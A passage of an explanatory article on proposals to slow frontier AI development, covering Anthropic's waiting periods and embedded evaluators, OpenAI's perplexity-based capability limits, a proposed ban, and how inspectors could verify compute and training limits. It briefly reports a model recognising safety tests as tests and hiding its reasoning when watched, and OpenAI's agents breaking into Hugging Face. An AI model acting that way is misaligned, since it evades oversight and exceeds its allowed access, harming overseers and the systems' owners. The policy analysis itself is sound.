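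Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds and would leave them to an expert agency. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, but a company can calculate it before training. Congress would be letting the agency stop a training run based on a measurement the agency would first have to develop.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would constrain companies. He thinks a company could satisfy a risk-assessment rule with a document written for the purpose, and notes that Anthropic itself wrote a framework for California's SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. The power to block a model would constrain companies somewhat, but only if regulators can tell when to use it.

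### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has put some of this into practice. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research, although it may use it for safety and security work. It also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait longer if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

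The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until the filters that catch misuse improve.

Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, and it is no longer waiting for every rival to act first. But a 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. If Anthropic finished such a model every 90 days, the wait would keep the newest one out of capability research only about 16% of the time. Amodei also describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic has already dropped one pledge to pause.

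Anthropic's shareholders may also press for speed. The company first sold shares to the public in November. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, its prospectus states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This shows how little outsiders could hold the company to, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because lawyers write prospectuses to promise as little as possible.

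### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise about pace. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside the largest banks. Anthropic began hosting evaluators in October with six staff from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic gave them company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors.

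CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits to METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can insist on removing information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

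In November, according to The Straits Times, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders could not easily have learned this without the arrangement. Legislators deciding whether to limit AI self-improvement should want the same figure from every company.

It also has gaps. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators of frontier models include financial and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiner, the company chooses its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. OpenAI has promised similar access, but CNA reports that both companies first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The ban on examining architecture is also awkward, because a breakthrough in how models are built could be what a limit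 on pace is meant to catch. A law could fix the selection problem fairly easily by having a regulator assign the evaluators, which would require no new science.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed an agreed threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, A News reported.

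OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence but left open who would enforce them and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It suggested measuring capability by perplexity, combined with other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes text that the model hasn't seen in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

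perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to one correct token, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would score 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published the company's scores. He reported them as log-perplexity, the average in the formula before taking the exponential. The percentages below assume natural logarithms and are geometric averages.

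| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the limit should be or when it would start.

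Perplexity has an advantage over computing power because it partly reflects companies' continuing progress in getting better models from the same amount of computation, which a computing threshold misses. Developers can also forecast the score. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the finished model's performance on the company's code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A regulator could therefore ask for a forecast before training began.

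### Why the scores are hard to compare

Each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and this changes the score. Suppose two models each assign the same passage a total log-probability of −138.6. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, that model scores exp(1.386), or 4.0. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 125, that model scores exp(1.109), or about 3.0. The second model looks considerably better, although both predicted the passage equally well.

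Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides by the text's size in bytes. If the passage takes up 500 bytes, both models get 0.4 bits per byte, however they split it. This solves the tokenizer problem but still requires everyone to use the same text.

OpenAI's scores come from a held-out copy of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for one of its models only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test text. Publishing a common test text wouldn't work for long, since companies could train on it, by accident or on purpose. A government laboratory could keep a secret text and test each company's models on it, but the companies would have to trust the laboratory with access to their models.

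Perplexity also misses capability gains from step-by-step reasoning, even large ones, because it measures the model after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period, so the proposal would have to depend heavily on its "other tests".

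Companies have so far tried to get the lowest perplexity score they can. A legal limit would give them a reason to want a higher one, so a developer might leave out training data that resembles the test while keeping its model strong at everything else. Perplexity would be useful now for tracking one company's progress over time, but it is not ready to be a legal limit that applies to several companies.

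The condition for raising the limit isn't ready either. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, but monitoring seems to be getting harder. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. If monitoring doesn't improve, developers who had agreed to the limit would have to choose between stopping for years and weakening the condition.

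### The case for a ban

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said in response to Amodei's essay that slowing down wasn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the act as a permanent prohibition, whereas the October 2025 statement left room to lift its prohibition. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning his own bill, and other campaigners want a freeze on advanced AI.

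Amodei's plan doesn't address one argument for a ban. If regulators approve ever more capable models one at a time, each approval depends on tests that models may recognise as tests, and regulators can't reverse a mistake that leads to permanent loss of control. With a hypothetical 2% chance of such a mistake in each new generation, the chance of at least one over 20 generations would be about one in three. The total risk grows with each approval whatever the figure is. A ban avoids this risk, and regulators don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

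People would also give up less under a ban than it first appears. Rodriguez points out that they could keep using today's models if companies stopped building more powerful ones, and that science, medicine and business have barely begun to use them. People would lose the benefits that only a superintelligence could provide, which Amodei thinks are large.

The harder problem is defining superintelligence in law. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits. A definition based on outperforming humans at essentially all mental tasks would require a list of tasks and a way to measure performance on them. AI systems already exceed most people at some of these tasks and do badly at others, so a company could stay within the law by leaving its model poor at a few. A company could also discover that it had broken the law only after training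 the model, when the dangerous system already existed.

Casar speaks of AI "too powerful for humans to control", which is closer to the actual danger. But nobody can safely test a finished system for this, and a company would always say it was in control. Legislators could instead use something measurable, such as computing power or perplexity, but this would ban some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Officials would have an easier question to settle if a freeze applied to anything more capable than existing models, since they wouldn't have to decide what counts as superhuman.

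An enforceable ban would probably become a cap on some measured quantity. It would differ from OpenAI's proposal mainly in who sets the limit and who may raise it. The sponsors want Congress to decide, whereas Altman and Brockman want companies and others to agree on shared standards and adjust them. The sponsors are right that Congress should decide, given how often companies have changed their own safety rules. The ban's permanence would be harder to defend if researchers showed that such a system was safe, though a later Congress could repeal the ban.

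### What inspectors would have to detect

American officials could use court orders to get Anthropic's records, but not a Chinese laboratory's. A limit agreed between states would therefore need a way to verify that each side was keeping to it.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With servers and cooling, these would draw around 40 megawatts, and analysts can find a site of that size from satellite images and power records. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. As training methods improve, smaller clusters can produce the same model, so this check gets harder every year.

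In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to advanced AI development, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have governments monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a number that fits in two servers. Satellites would not help find clusters this small, so inspectors would have to trace new chips from the factory and find many of those already sold. Chip location checks might help once someone has tested them against determined smugglers.

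Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a short code identifying the model's current state. The developer would later hand over a full account of the training run. Inspectors would check it against the codes and repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers they trusted. If the developer had falsified 5% of the parts, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts would expose it about 95% of the time.

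This works only on chips that inspectors know about and whose records nobody can alter. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences without missing deliberate cheating. The method would also expose company secrets unless inspectors worked on sealed equipment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. They added that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested.

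Internal use of a model is the hardest thing to check. From outside, a data centre running a new model to design its successor looks much like one running a model to answer customers' questions. Even a detailed record of chip activity might not reveal the purpose of the work.

| What inspectors must detect | Methods available now | Methods still in research |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Satellite images, power and sales records, site visits | Location checks that resist smugglers, ways to find small hidden clusters |
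| Large training runs | Company records, interviews with staff | Tamper-resistant chip records, secure devices for monitoring and repeating runs |
| Use of a model for AI research | Embedded evaluators, whistleblowers, internal access logs | Reliable checks without people inside |

24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that Amodei ranks possible international agreements in rising order of difficulty: bans on clearly dangerous uses, common tests before release, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a broad slowdown or pause. He thinks a pause is unlikely soon because states could cheat. But a speed limit, which may be easier for governments to accept than a pause, would be harder for them to check. Large training runs leave traces in power use and chip records, while a state could break a rule on internal use simply by giving its new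 model a different task.

### What governments have agreed so far

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called simply an AI dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcements set up further talks but contained no limit on AI development and no inspections.

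Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had grounds for suspicion because Amodei had combined his call for cooperation with one for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He thinks those controls give the United States room to slow down, but Chinese officials could reasonably think an agreement on those terms would lock in China's disadvantage.

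An incident channel is still worth having. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials would need a quick way to explain that it was an accident. The channel might also get the two countries used to sharing technical information, which any inspection scheme would require.

Britain wants the G20 to agree on Andy Burnham's "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. So far the compact is a proposal from one government. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. The compact as Burnham has described it doesn't limit the pace of AI development, though the independent checks he wants could help build the expertise a later limit would need.

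### Whether limits should wait for verification

The argument for waiting is that honest countries would obey a limit nobody can verify, while dishonest ones would gain from it. This happened when the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and secretly expanded its weapons programme. States later spent more than six years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

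The history of nuclear testing supports the opposite view, that verification gets built because people demand a limit. When governments began negotiating a test ban in 1958, experts struggled to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The American government responded by funding a large seismology programme, including a worldwide network of about 120 standard instruments. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned the tests they could already detect, in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests for later. By the time states agreed on a complete ban in 1996, a much better monitoring system was possible, and it has since detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

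Those negotiations are the better guide, because companies and governments have little reason to pay for AI inspection methods until someone might use them. Three years after governments began writing rules based on computing power, they still can't independently check what companies report. But demand for a limit may not be enough. The talks on biological weapons failed even though many governments wanted inspections, and the US Senate rejected the complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999 despite the monitoring. The methods for detecting nuclear tests also took decades to develop, while Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in training as early as 2027.

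Governments could avoid the choice by following the example of the 1963 treaty. They could limit what they can already check, such as very large training runs at known sites, and fund research on how to check the rest. This would leave small hidden clusters and internal use uncontrolled for now, so it would reduce the danger less than its supporters would like. But it would give inspectors practice and a place to test new methods.

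Limits within one country don't have to wait. Congress could give evaluators a legal right of entry, protect whistleblowers and fine any company that broke the waiting period, all without having to trust China. The remaining objection is that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones. This is a serious objection to stopping for years but a much weaker one to a 60-day wait, because Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most, according to Parekh. Several waits a year could still add up, and Congress would have to review the rule as the lead changed.
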